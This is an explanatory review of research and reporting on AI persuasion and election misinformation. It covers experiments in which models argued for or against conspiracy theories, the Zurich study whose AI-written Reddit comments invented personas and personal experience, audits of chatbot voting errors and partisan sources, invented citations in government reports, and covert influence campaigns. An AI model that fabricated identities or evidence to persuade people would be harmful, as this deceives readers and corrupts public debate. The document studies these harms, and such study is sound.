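In all three experiments with GPT-4o, people who already tended to believe in conspiracies were harder to talk out of their theory, relative to how easily the model could talk them into it. Neither initial trust in AI nor political ideology consistently predicted how much people's beliefs changed, and ideology mattered in only one experiment.

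For the July 2026 version, the researchers also pooled the experiments and estimated a "swing" for different kinds of people, the expected difference in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. A large swing means that a model can change a person's belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief rises more easily than it falls. Someone whose belief would rise 20 points or fall 5 has the same swing as someone whose belief would rise 5 or fall 20, although only the first is especially vulnerable to false theories.

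A false belief affects more people if its holder passes it on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers then calculated

sharing score = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing

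with the likelihood running from 0 to 1. A post with a stance of 90 scores 10 if its author has a 25 percent chance of sharing it, and 30 if the chance is 75 percent. Someone who becomes convinced of a theory but would never post about it scores zero both times. This makes the score a better guide to public influence than belief alone, but it still measures what people say they would do with a post that nobody else will see.

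### Which model people preferred

In the separate experiments with modified and standard GPT-4o, people gave higher ratings to the model that argued for their theory. With the modified version, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against. They also found it more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more (by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). They rated the two models about equally unbiased. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so a model that agreed with them may have seemed friendlier.

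The result reverses when Costello and colleagues pool conversations from all the experiments, including only those in which the model argued for the side it was given. The model then gets better ratings when it argues against the theories.

Both results can be correct because the pooled data include a different mix of models. GPT-4o nearly always complied in the first two experiments, so leaving out refusals changes little there. The reversal probably comes from the truth instruction and the newer models. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, so it contributes many conversations against them and few in favour. If people like talking to GPT-5.2 more than to the other models, the pooled ratings will favour debunking even if people don't prefer to hear their theory debunked. Comparing ratings within a single experiment that used one model avoids this problem, but the results may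 not apply to newer models.

### Debunking before the facts are in

A model can draw on years of published rebuttals to most well-known conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking on theories too new to have such a record. They recruited people within days of two events: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analyzed 472 people who held conspiratorial beliefs about the first event and 1,042 who held them about the second.

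Some participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their theory, some read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest discussed with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death. The fact list lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the pet chat. The debunking effects are smaller than the 12 or 13 points in the experiments with GPT-4o, but the participants were not limited to people near the middle of the scale, and comparing with a neutral chat is a stricter test than measuring belief before and after.

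A list of evidence does not respond to the particular reason a person gives for being suspicious, so the list's failure does not necessarily conflict with *Just the facts*. That experiment, with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the debunking conversation and identified relevant evidence as the key ingredient.

After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and logic than it did against older theories. Its replies more often included calls for caution, open questions and recommendations of credible sources. Urging caution is sound reasoning when evidence is scarce, but it would also lower belief in a real conspiracy that nobody had yet proved. The researchers acknowledge that some unfolding events could involve such a conspiracy.

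After Kirk's death, the model had more facts available and used them, but it also put more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories do. One of the study's examples is "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families." That is a fair reason not to spread a rumour, but it is irrelevant to whether the rumour is true. A model that uses it to change someone's belief is therefore committing a fallacy, even though its conclusion is probably correct.

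In 34 conversations, 7 of them with people in the main analysis, the model also wrongly denied that Kirk had been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not substantially change the immediate effects, but they show the risk of using a model to debunk claims about events it may have no information about.

Some results suggested that scepticism carried over to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a Secret Service agent spotted another gunman hiding on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. However, the debunking conversation after Kirk's death made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

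### From false theories to contested positions

People in the four main experiments chose conspiracy theories they were unsure about. Many voters are surer of their politics, and arguments for US presidential candidates moved them by only a couple of points. The 12-point shifts are therefore more relevant to unfamiliar policies or new accusations against a politician than to long-held loyalties.

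The finding that truth has no automatic advantage applies to the factual claims in a political argument, such as whether crime has risen, and not to the contested position itself.

The truth instruction would probably reduce persuasion less on contested political positions than on conspiracy theories. GPT-4o sometimes changed sides when it had to argue truthfully for a conspiracy theory, presumably because the facts contradicted it. On a minimum wage or an immigration rule, accurate facts support both sides, so a model could follow the instruction and still argue just as forcefully. The instruction also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the election experiments, the models were told to stay truthful, but those arguing for right-wing candidates still made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

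Paltering is also harder to identify when a position is contested. A checker who knows that a theory is false can tell that something is missing from an argument for it, even when every claim is true, but can't rely on this when the right conclusion is in dispute. An instruction to be truthful should remove the invented study of 4,000 teenagers from the first argument for lowering Velmark's voting age. But the model could still cite the correct turnout figures from the East without mentioning the West.

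## What has been observed outside experiments

In the experiments on candidates and conspiracy theories, researchers decided who talked to which model and asked participants for their opinions before and after. Nobody has that control over a Reddit thread, a voter's question to a chatbot or the drafting of a government report. Records of these can show what models wrote and sometimes who repeated it, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind.

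### Undisclosed accounts on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates without telling the other participants. Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?*

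The Zurich team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For each post, their system wrote 16 candidate replies, a model judge ranked them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. Some replies drew on other models' guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The released data do not show which model wrote which comment, so the figures are for all three models combined.

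Jaidka and Ahmed had Llama 3.3 70B label every comment. These are some of the results.

| What the comment did | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 1,112 | 72.6% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Referred to the identity of the other person or a group | 707 | 46.1% |
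| Claimed an identity for its author | 657 | 42.9% |
| Generalized from a few cases | 313 | 20.4% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 59 | 3.9% |

The first and third rows add up to 165.9 percent, so at least 65.9 percent of the comments both conceded something and disagreed with something. That is a common and legitimate way to argue. But the claims to an identity and to personal experience were false, because the language model that wrote the comments had neither.

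One of the published comments includes the words "I work in tech" and describes construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts. Readers take this as a firsthand account, so when a model writes it, it is invented evidence, like a made-up survey.

An honest anecdote is weak evidence, but it does carry some information. By Bayes' rule, a listener should update the odds that a claim is true as follows:

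odds after = odds before × P(story if the claim is true) / P(story if the claim is false)

Suppose the claim is that most immigrant families in a town favour strict border control. Perhaps 30 percent of commenters could tell a supporting story about their own family if the claim is true, and 10 percent if it is false. A sincere story then triples the odds that the claim is true. A model that is allowed to invent a family can produce the story whether or not the claim is true, so its story should leave the odds unchanged. A reader who thinks the author is human will triple them anyway. Similar stories from several accounts make the error worse, because the accounts look like independent witnesses.

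In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Willison quotes an AI-generated comment whose supposed author is a "center-right centrist" with a wife whose parents came from El Salvador. The comment says that her relatives have never voted Republican, but that all except two aunts are strict about immigration control. A careful reader might have noticed that it first describes the wife's mother as an immigrant and later says she was born just inside the US border. Even if the family were real, its views would be weak evidence about immigrants in general, so the story also encourages a hasty generalization.

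A document of planned prompts included an instruction for the models not to lie about "facts and real events", but also the line "you are allowed to make up a persona". These instructions conflict in practice because a persona's past consists of supposed real events. The comment about El Salvador, for example, uses a persona's past to support a factual point about immigrant families.

The Zurich team's draft paper reported that the accounts won people over three to six times as often as human commenters did. Willison also argues that this gap may reflect the advantage of lying about oneself, if the models could invent whatever experience suited the argument and most people could not. To measure how much of the gap came from such lies, the researchers would have needed a group of accounts that made no personal claims.

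Jaidka and Ahmed's figure for identity claims, 42.9 percent, is a safer estimate of how often the models posed as someone than their figure for appeals to experience, 64.7 percent. They reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but for appeals to experience they relied on an earlier study that had validated the same labelling scheme. At least 334 comments have the experience label without claiming any identity, and one excerpt printed as an example is a general defence of school detention with no first-person claim.

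The paper's abstract also lists confirmation bias first among the especially common cues to biased thinking, but in the results it appears in 24.4 percent of comments, less often than four of the other seven kinds. The labelling rules counted it only when a comment suppressed or dismissed evidence against its position, and excluded ordinary one-sided advocacy. So the study doesn't measure how often the comments misled people by leaving something out, which is probably the most common fault in a persuasive text. No one checked whether the studies and laws in the 74.8 percent existed.

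Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts argued very differently from people on the same forum. Most human comments in earlier samples made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. These samples came from other threads and other labelling efforts, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads still has to be done. The analysis also doesn't connect tactics to deltas, so it cannot show that the invented lives persuaded people.

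The experiment became notorious for its ethics. The researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that there was no need to experiment on people who had not consented, because other researchers had already studied the risk extensively. The university formally warned the lead researcher but defended the project as valuable and low-risk. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study morally and legally wrong, and Reddit banned the accounts.

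### Wrong answers about how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organizations tested how chatbots handled questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as when the polls close. A voter who asks this hasn't given the chatbot a side to argue, whereas the Reddit accounts had instructions to persuade.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest test, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covered 63 close races and 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what people type. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics got some fact wrong or gave outdated information.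 These included 5.9 percent of the answers that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer to 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

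NPR reported the companies' replies in November 2026. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which software sends questions directly to a model. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The broadcaster VOA reported a similar dispute over a 2024 test, in which raters judged 51 percent of chatbot answers about elections inaccurate and 13 percent biased. Meta objected that its public product would have done better than the developer version. The objection is partly reasonable, since a company can add web search and election warnings to its own app. But campaigns and other companies build their tools on the developer version, so its errors also reach the public.

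For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, *Washington Post* reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 results. In 48 percent of cases the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22 percent of the time.

Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, turned the first figure into "a nearly 48-percent error rate", which counts guides that named no district as wrong. About 11 percent of all guides named a wrong district (22 percent of the remaining 52 percent). Whether omissions count as errors also affects how the chatbots rank. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest mistakes about districts mainly because they usually didn't name one, while Claude and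 Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

Some of the voter guides contained fabrications. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Others contained errors about real people. Claude introduced its Wyoming guide with "Here's what I can confirm" and named two Senate candidates who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. Schaul and Duncan traced several errors to websites that AI tools had largely written. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a wrong district from a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". The owner has since corrected the error. Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the reporters contacted the company.

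Mistakes like these can keep someone from voting, so they matter more directly than a bad argument does. They differ from persuasion with false evidence because they don't favour a side. An invented Senate race in Missouri helps nobody, and a wrong deadline harms supporters of every party who read it. The rate of such errors therefore can't be used to judge whether a chatbot is pushing voters towards a side. A chatbot could get every date and district right and still describe the candidates unfairly.

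### Slanted sources in answers about candidates

Gardner's figures give some indication of how often answers mislead without a clear error. Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1 percent of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9 percent had either a clear error or a misleading claim. So 5.8 percent misled without a clear error, and a checker that looks only for false statements would miss these answers, which are more than half of the faulty ones. Gardner does not say how many of them favoured a candidate, so 5.8 percent is at best an upper limit on how often answers misled in a candidate's favour, and it covers only what the reviewers noticed.

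Chatbots sometimes cite pink slime sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, described an audit of this in *Politico*, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results. The analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites had recently covered. Of 168 answers, 81 (48.2 percent) cited a pink slime site, ranging from 7 of 24 for Grok to 17 of 24 for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

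A chatbot that summarizes a partisan source can give a one-sided answer without saying anything false or intending to argue. Suppose a site funded by one party's supporters accurately reports that a candidate for mayor of Velmark's capital missed 14 council votes, but leaves out that she was ill. A chatbot that summarizes the article repeats this selection of facts and misleads readers with true statements, as paltering does. The summary also removes clues that might have warned a reader of the original page, such as its slogans or nearby headlines.

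The 48.2 percent doesn't measure how often voters encounter such sites, because NewsGuard's analysts built their questions from stories the sites had covered, and few other outlets may have written about some of them. In Innovating for the Public Good's test, which started from common searches, partisan outlets made up 8.3 percent of the citations when the questions repeated attacks on candidates. The first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of citations, so an answer with one partisan source among ten citations counts fully in the first but only as a tenth in the second. In the NewsGuard audit, only 13 of the 168 answers (7.7 percent) cited pink slime sites alone in their text.

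The wording of a question greatly changed which sources were cited. Gardner reports that on questions about attacks, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18 to 4 percent, while the share to local news rose to 31 percent. Social media, fact-checkers and partisan outlets also gained. Someone who asks "Is it true that she wants to abolish the police?" therefore gets an answer based on different sources than someone who asks what her policies are. Some of this shift is appropriate, since an encyclopedia may not cover last week's accusation. But it also means that a campaign can influence which sources the chatbot uses by getting people to ask about an attack.

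Neither audit can show whether chatbots favour a party. The seven products cited left-leaning pink slime sites in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent, but the NewsGuard analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish much more often. Innovating for the Public Good tested only attacks on Democrats, so it offers no comparison with attacks on Republicans. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, whose project examines such questions, said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

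A chatbot can also mislead by treating a settled matter as open. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", although official reviews had upheld the result several times. The phrase contains no checkable falsehood, but it suggests that the evidence is evenly divided. Chatbots that avoid taking sides on contested positions can easily make this mistake with questions of fact.

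An audit by Forum AI, described in *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, found at least one error in 27 percent of chatbots' answers about the economy, prices and tariffs, and in 45 percent of those about Iran and war powers. Errors appeared in 44 percent of answers about breaking news and 26 percent of those about lasting topics. The chatbots also attributed quotations to the wrong public figures hundreds of times. Such a mistake can create a straw man by presenting a stranger's careless remark as an opponent's position.

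These errors can persist after a fact-checker has published a correction. In August, the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online, on subjects that included wars and AI-generated images. Several models gave it misinformation both before and after it had written about the claims. Evidently, a chatbot may not find a published correction, or may not give it more weight than the original falsehood.

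Sometimes people fabricate the evidence and the chatbot repeats it. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Major poll aggregators, including *The New York Times*, had used its numbers, and one aggregator removed 17 of the firm's polls from its averages. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm had by then appeared in chatbot answers about 15 midterm races. Web search did not prevent this, because the polls were on reputable sites. An automated fact-checker that searched the same sites in early October would probably have rated the numbers as accurate.

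### Invented sources in official documents

Officials who use a model to draft a document can give its invented facts the authority of their office. In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to draft a resolution on restricting phones in schools. The news site *Alaska Beacon* found that the resolution cited academic studies that do not exist. Bishop said she had noticed the problem and sent the state education board corrected references before it voted, but faulty references remained in the corrected version.

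Staff of the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø used AI to help prepare a 2025 report on closing schools and kindergartens. The local newspaper *iTromsø* could find fewer than half of the works in the report's reference list, and the municipality admitted what had happened.

In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the works the report cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one, on adolescent anxiety, said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems, and officials corrected the report. *The Washington Post* found that some references contained a text marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. Someone therefore probably used ChatGPT for part of the report, but unlike the officials in Alaska and Tromsø, the White House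 did not confirm it.

Each of these policies is contested, and an invented study in its favour does not make it wrong. Some real research on phones in schools, for example, supports restrictions. Invented studies do harm because they leave readers who disagree with no evidence to examine. A parent in Tromsø who wants to dispute a study's findings on school size must first discover that the study does not exist.

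The corrections also cast doubt on the reasoning. When a writer replaces a false reference with a real one but leaves the sentence it supports unchanged, the writer evidently reached the conclusion first and then looked for a source. People did this long before language models existed, but a model makes it easier by inventing a reference that fits the sentence perfectly. Real studies tend to fit less well because they have limits and exceptions.

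These cases show that invented sources can get past the staff who are supposed to check them. Nobody has examined a random sample of official reports, so it is not known how often this happens. Journalists found these cases because searching for a study's title quickly reveals whether it exists. The same search would not catch a report that ignored contrary studies or misstated real ones. The known cases are therefore of little use in estimating how often officials use models to select evidence, which is probably the more common problem.

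Those officials seem to have been careless, but others forge evidence on purpose. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a covert Russian campaign to shape opinion in other countries. *The Record* reported that, according to OpenAI, the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

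A forged leak is harder to check than an invented citation. Readers can look up a citation and find that the source does not exist, but they do not expect to find a secret document in a library. Official denials may not settle the matter either, because a government would also deny a genuine leak. The "classified documents" in the model's argument for chemtrails were hard to check for the same reasons.

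OpenAI disclosed an Iranian campaign at the same time. Its operators used seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. The campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention. The contrast suggests that operators needed more than text to reach an audience. The Russian operators had an office with local staff and the Iranian ones had outlets willing to print their articles, while the comments competed with everything else on the platform. But OpenAI mainly sees what happens on its own service, and successful campaigns are less likely to get caught, so its cases may understate what such operations achieve.

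### Why elections have not visibly changed

Conversations with models have repeatedly changed people's opinions in large experiments, but they are not known to have decided any election. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks this is roughly what one should expect. Simon argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting a person's attention. Participants in the experiments were paid to keep talking to a chatbot, while a voter at home can close the window and has many other things to look at. Simon adds that a view is harder to change once someone holds it.

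Cost estimates partly support him. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving is much smaller than the near-zero price of generating text would suggest, because most of the money still goes on finding people who will listen.

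This argument applies more strongly to campaigns that have to seek out their audience than to chatbots that people choose to consult. A voter who asks Copilot about a candidate is already paying attention, and may well trust the answer more than an advertisement. But chatbots usually have no instruction to favour a candidate, so the voters who are easiest to reach mostly get answers that aren't meant to persuade them. A widely used chatbot with a consistent slant would be more worrying, whether its developer intended the slant or it came from the sources. The audits of 2026 were not designed to rule out such a slant.

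The strongest evidence for a modest effect would be a good measurement that found one. No such measurement exists, and some arithmetic shows why it is hard to make. The effect on an election is roughly

change in vote share = share of voters reached × net push to one side × lasting shift per person

Wilkins reports that the Pew Research Center found in October 2026 that 8 percent of Americans had asked a chatbot for election information. Suppose all of these people got answers that favoured the same party, and the answers moved their votes by 2 points. That is about as much as the advocates for US presidential candidates achieved in the laboratory. The total effect would be 0.08 × 1 × 2, or 0.16 percentage points. If 60 percent of the answers favoured one party and 40 percent the other, the difference would be 0.2 and the total effect about 0.03 points.

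The table shows how many people a study would need to detect such effects. It assumes that the study compares voters exposed at the given rate with an equally large group that used no chatbots, and that votes split about evenly. It also assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

| Voters reached | Net push | Shift per person reached | Effect on vote share | People needed in each group |
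|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (as in a laboratory) | All one way | 2 points | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% | All one way | 2 points | 1 point | 39,200 |
| 8% | All one way | 2 points | 0.16 points | 1.5 million |
| 8% | 60% to 40% | 2 points | 0.03 points | 38 million |

No political survey is large enough to detect the effects in the last two rows. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, nearly twenty times the 0.16-point effect in the third row. An effect that small can still matter in a close election. In a congressional race with 300,000 votes, 0.16 points is 480 people. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 960 votes, which is more than the winning margin in some races.

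The best reply to Simon is therefore that politics could have changed without anyone being able to detect it. Small effects can't be distinguished from random variation, and large ones can cancel out. If two equally large parties each use models to win over a tenth of the other's supporters, many people change their minds but the totals stay the same. Comparing voters who use chatbots with those who don't would not help much, because the two groups probably also differ in age, education and interest in politics. If nearly everyone eventually uses the same few chatbots, researchers will have few unexposed voters to compare them with.

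This reply explains why evidence of an effect is missing, but the evidence would also be missing if there were no effect. The lack of visible change does rule out the most alarming predictions. If models had pushed half the electorate 10 points in the same direction, the result would have shifted by 5 points, and pollsters and parties would have noticed a shift they could not explain. The effect could still be anywhere from zero to large enough to matter only in close races. Researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the midterms did not narrow this range. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that fundamental questions remain about how reliable and effective the technology is.

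The 2026 audits recorded chatbots' answers but not their effect on readers, and opinion polls don't record what chatbots told the respondents. Researchers could measure the effect better by offering randomly chosen voters a chatbot subscription or a reminder to ask about local races, then comparing their opinions after the election with those of voters who received neither. They would also need the participants' conversations, with consent, to tell whether a change of opinion followed a true statement, a false one or a misleading selection of facts.

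Vote totals would still not capture all of the harm. If a council closes a school after reading about research that was never done, it has decided on worse evidence than it believed it had, even if the decision was right and no voter changed sides.

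## Why users believe false arguments and what helps them

A chatbot's invented study can mislead only people who read and believe it. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults have used a chatbot. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 people about politics in March for *Views on AI in elections* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 1,036 people over the summer for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) and 2,140 in September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

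| What people do | Share of US adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots to search for information | about 40% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots to fact-check something they saw or heard | about 24% | Verasight |
| Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% | AP-NORC, September |
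| Use chatbots for news | 13% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Get information about the government from a chatbot at least daily | 11% | AP-NORC, summer |
| Have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% | AP-NORC, September |
| Go to a chatbot first to check election news | 4% | AP-NORC, summer |

The last row understates the role of AI in checking news. In the same poll, 37 percent said they search the internet first, and many searches now show an AI summary above the results.

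Only 7 percent of people trust chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for information about the government, and 71 percent trust them only a little or not at all, the worst result among the 15 sources in the summer poll. But while 41 percent think chatbots' answers are rarely or never factual, even more think so of campaign messages from the Republican Party (53 percent) and the Democratic Party (47 percent). A campaign claim may therefore gain credibility when a chatbot repeats it.

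Telling a survey that they distrust AI also does little to protect people from being persuaded by it in conversation. In the conspiracy theory experiments, people's initial trust in AI did not consistently predict how much a model changed their beliefs. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" but still spent hours going through the ballot with it. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces what a voter already thinks. When that happens, the voter becomes more confident without having learned much.

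### A friendly tone lowers people's guard

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people believe misinformation. They told 477 participants that the study was a trial of a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a very conversational style or a plainer one. One answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

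People found the conversational version of an answer more credible, even when the answer was absurd. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty answer makes people less likely to assume that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement, a mental shortcut they call the negative machine heuristic. The experiment covered a single exchange about health, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or how strong it is when people already hold political opinions.

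Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar effect among people who were free to check a chatbot's answers. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. The 199 participants used the chatbot to help them answer six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. It was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could open any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited.

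Whether participants checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others never did, so careful participants spent effort checking correct answers while trusting ones accepted errors. Payment was only £0.10 per question, so people might check more when they care about the result.

### Emotional wording hides faulty reasoning

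In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), language models added emotional wording to textbook fallacies without changing the argument. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching them play.

The test contained 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions. Three people labelled each argument with one of five fallacies or "none" and rated how convincing it was. Their macro-F1 fell from 56.3 out of 100 on the originals to about 48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5 percent. The share of arguments they labelled as fallacious also fell, from about 91 to 86 percent.

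People scored lowest, at 28.3, when they said an argument made them feel fear. They scored 43.7 when they felt nothing in particular and 52.8 when they felt enjoyment. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so missing a flaw may have made people more likely to be frightened by the argument.

The emotional wording made arguments barely more convincing (0.04 standard deviations). Participants gave most arguments the lowest possible rating for convincingness, probably because the arguments were crude and participants were looking for fallacies. A voter who reads a subtler argument without expecting a trick might react differently. The test also included no sound arguments, so a person who called every argument fallacious would have been right each time.

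### Political loyalty outweighs a straw man

In *Fallacies and biases* (Seremeta, Flecken and Andone, 2024), 20 left-leaning people read 30 short political exchanges. In 20 of the exchanges, the reply was a straw man. For example, one speaker wanted the country to do more for refugees fleeing war, and the other objected to letting in "anyone and everyone" without background checks. Participants were told to ignore their own views and rate the quality of each argument from 1 to 10.

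| Type of reply | Left-wing reply | Right-wing reply |
|---|---|---|
| No straw man | 7.09 | 3.12 |
| Straw man | 6.01 | 2.50 |

Replies from the participants' own side scored 3.66 points higher on average, while a straw man lowered a reply's score by only 0.85 points. A left-wing straw man therefore scored almost twice as high as a right-wing reply without one. Some of the replies without a straw man were also poor arguments, including one that accused an opponent of using "the gender card to justify murder", so the penalty for a straw man may be larger than 0.85 points.

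Participants' beliefs affected their ratings, but there was no clear sign that they affected whether people spotted the fallacy. When an interviewer asked participants to explain their ratings, they mentioned the distortion less than half of the time, whichever side it came from. Some may have noticed it without saying so. The study had only 20 participants, so it could not rule out a large difference between the sides. Its results also may not apply to people on the right.

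The participants marked down their own side's straw men, but not by enough to change which side they thought had argued better. A chatbot that argues for a user's own side therefore has an advantage even if the user can recognize a straw man.

### Why users cannot check everything

Conversations in the British policy experiments lasted nine minutes on average. In the most persuasive setup, the model made about 22 fact-checkable claims per conversation. A user who spent five minutes checking each claim, roughly the pace of the students in *HalluHard*, would need nearly two hours to check them all.

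Most users would check a few claims at most. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims, one of which is an invented study, and the user checks three at random. The chance of finding the invention is 3 in 20, or 15 percent. If six of the 20 claims are false, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18) = 0.68

or 68 percent. Finding one false claim is a good reason to doubt the rest, but at least three of the six would remain undetected.

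Users could spot false claims better than chance only if those claims looked different from true ones, and usually they don't. The invented study in the argument for lowering Velmark's voting age has a date, an institute and 4,000 participants. Such details often suggest that a human writer has consulted a source, but a model can produce them without one. People in the 2026 comparison of models with human debaters rarely noticed the difference.

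### How to tell a useful remedy from general distrust

A remedy should make people believe false claims less without making them reject true ones. Researchers can measure this as discernment:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

The figures in this table are invented, with belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment |
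|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| A tool that exposes false claims | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| A warning that makes people doubt everything | 45 | 35 | 10 |

The tool and the warning both lower belief in false claims by 25 points, so they would look equally good in a trial that showed people only false claims. But general distrust can also make people reject true claims. If 16 of a chatbot's 20 claims are true and a wary user rejects a quarter of the 20 at random, the user will on average reject four true claims for every false one. Such distrust does more good than harm only when most of the claims are false, as they were for some of the models that promoted conspiracy theories.

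### Verification tools

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to check the assistant's answer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the answer against evidence, which they either had to click before continuing or could choose to click. The rest had neither the icon nor the button.

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the icon alone was not enough. Nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice, which suggests that an optional tool would leave about half of users unprotected. Those who chose to click may also have been more suspicious from the start. A compulsory button avoids this selection problem, but few users would accept one after every answer.

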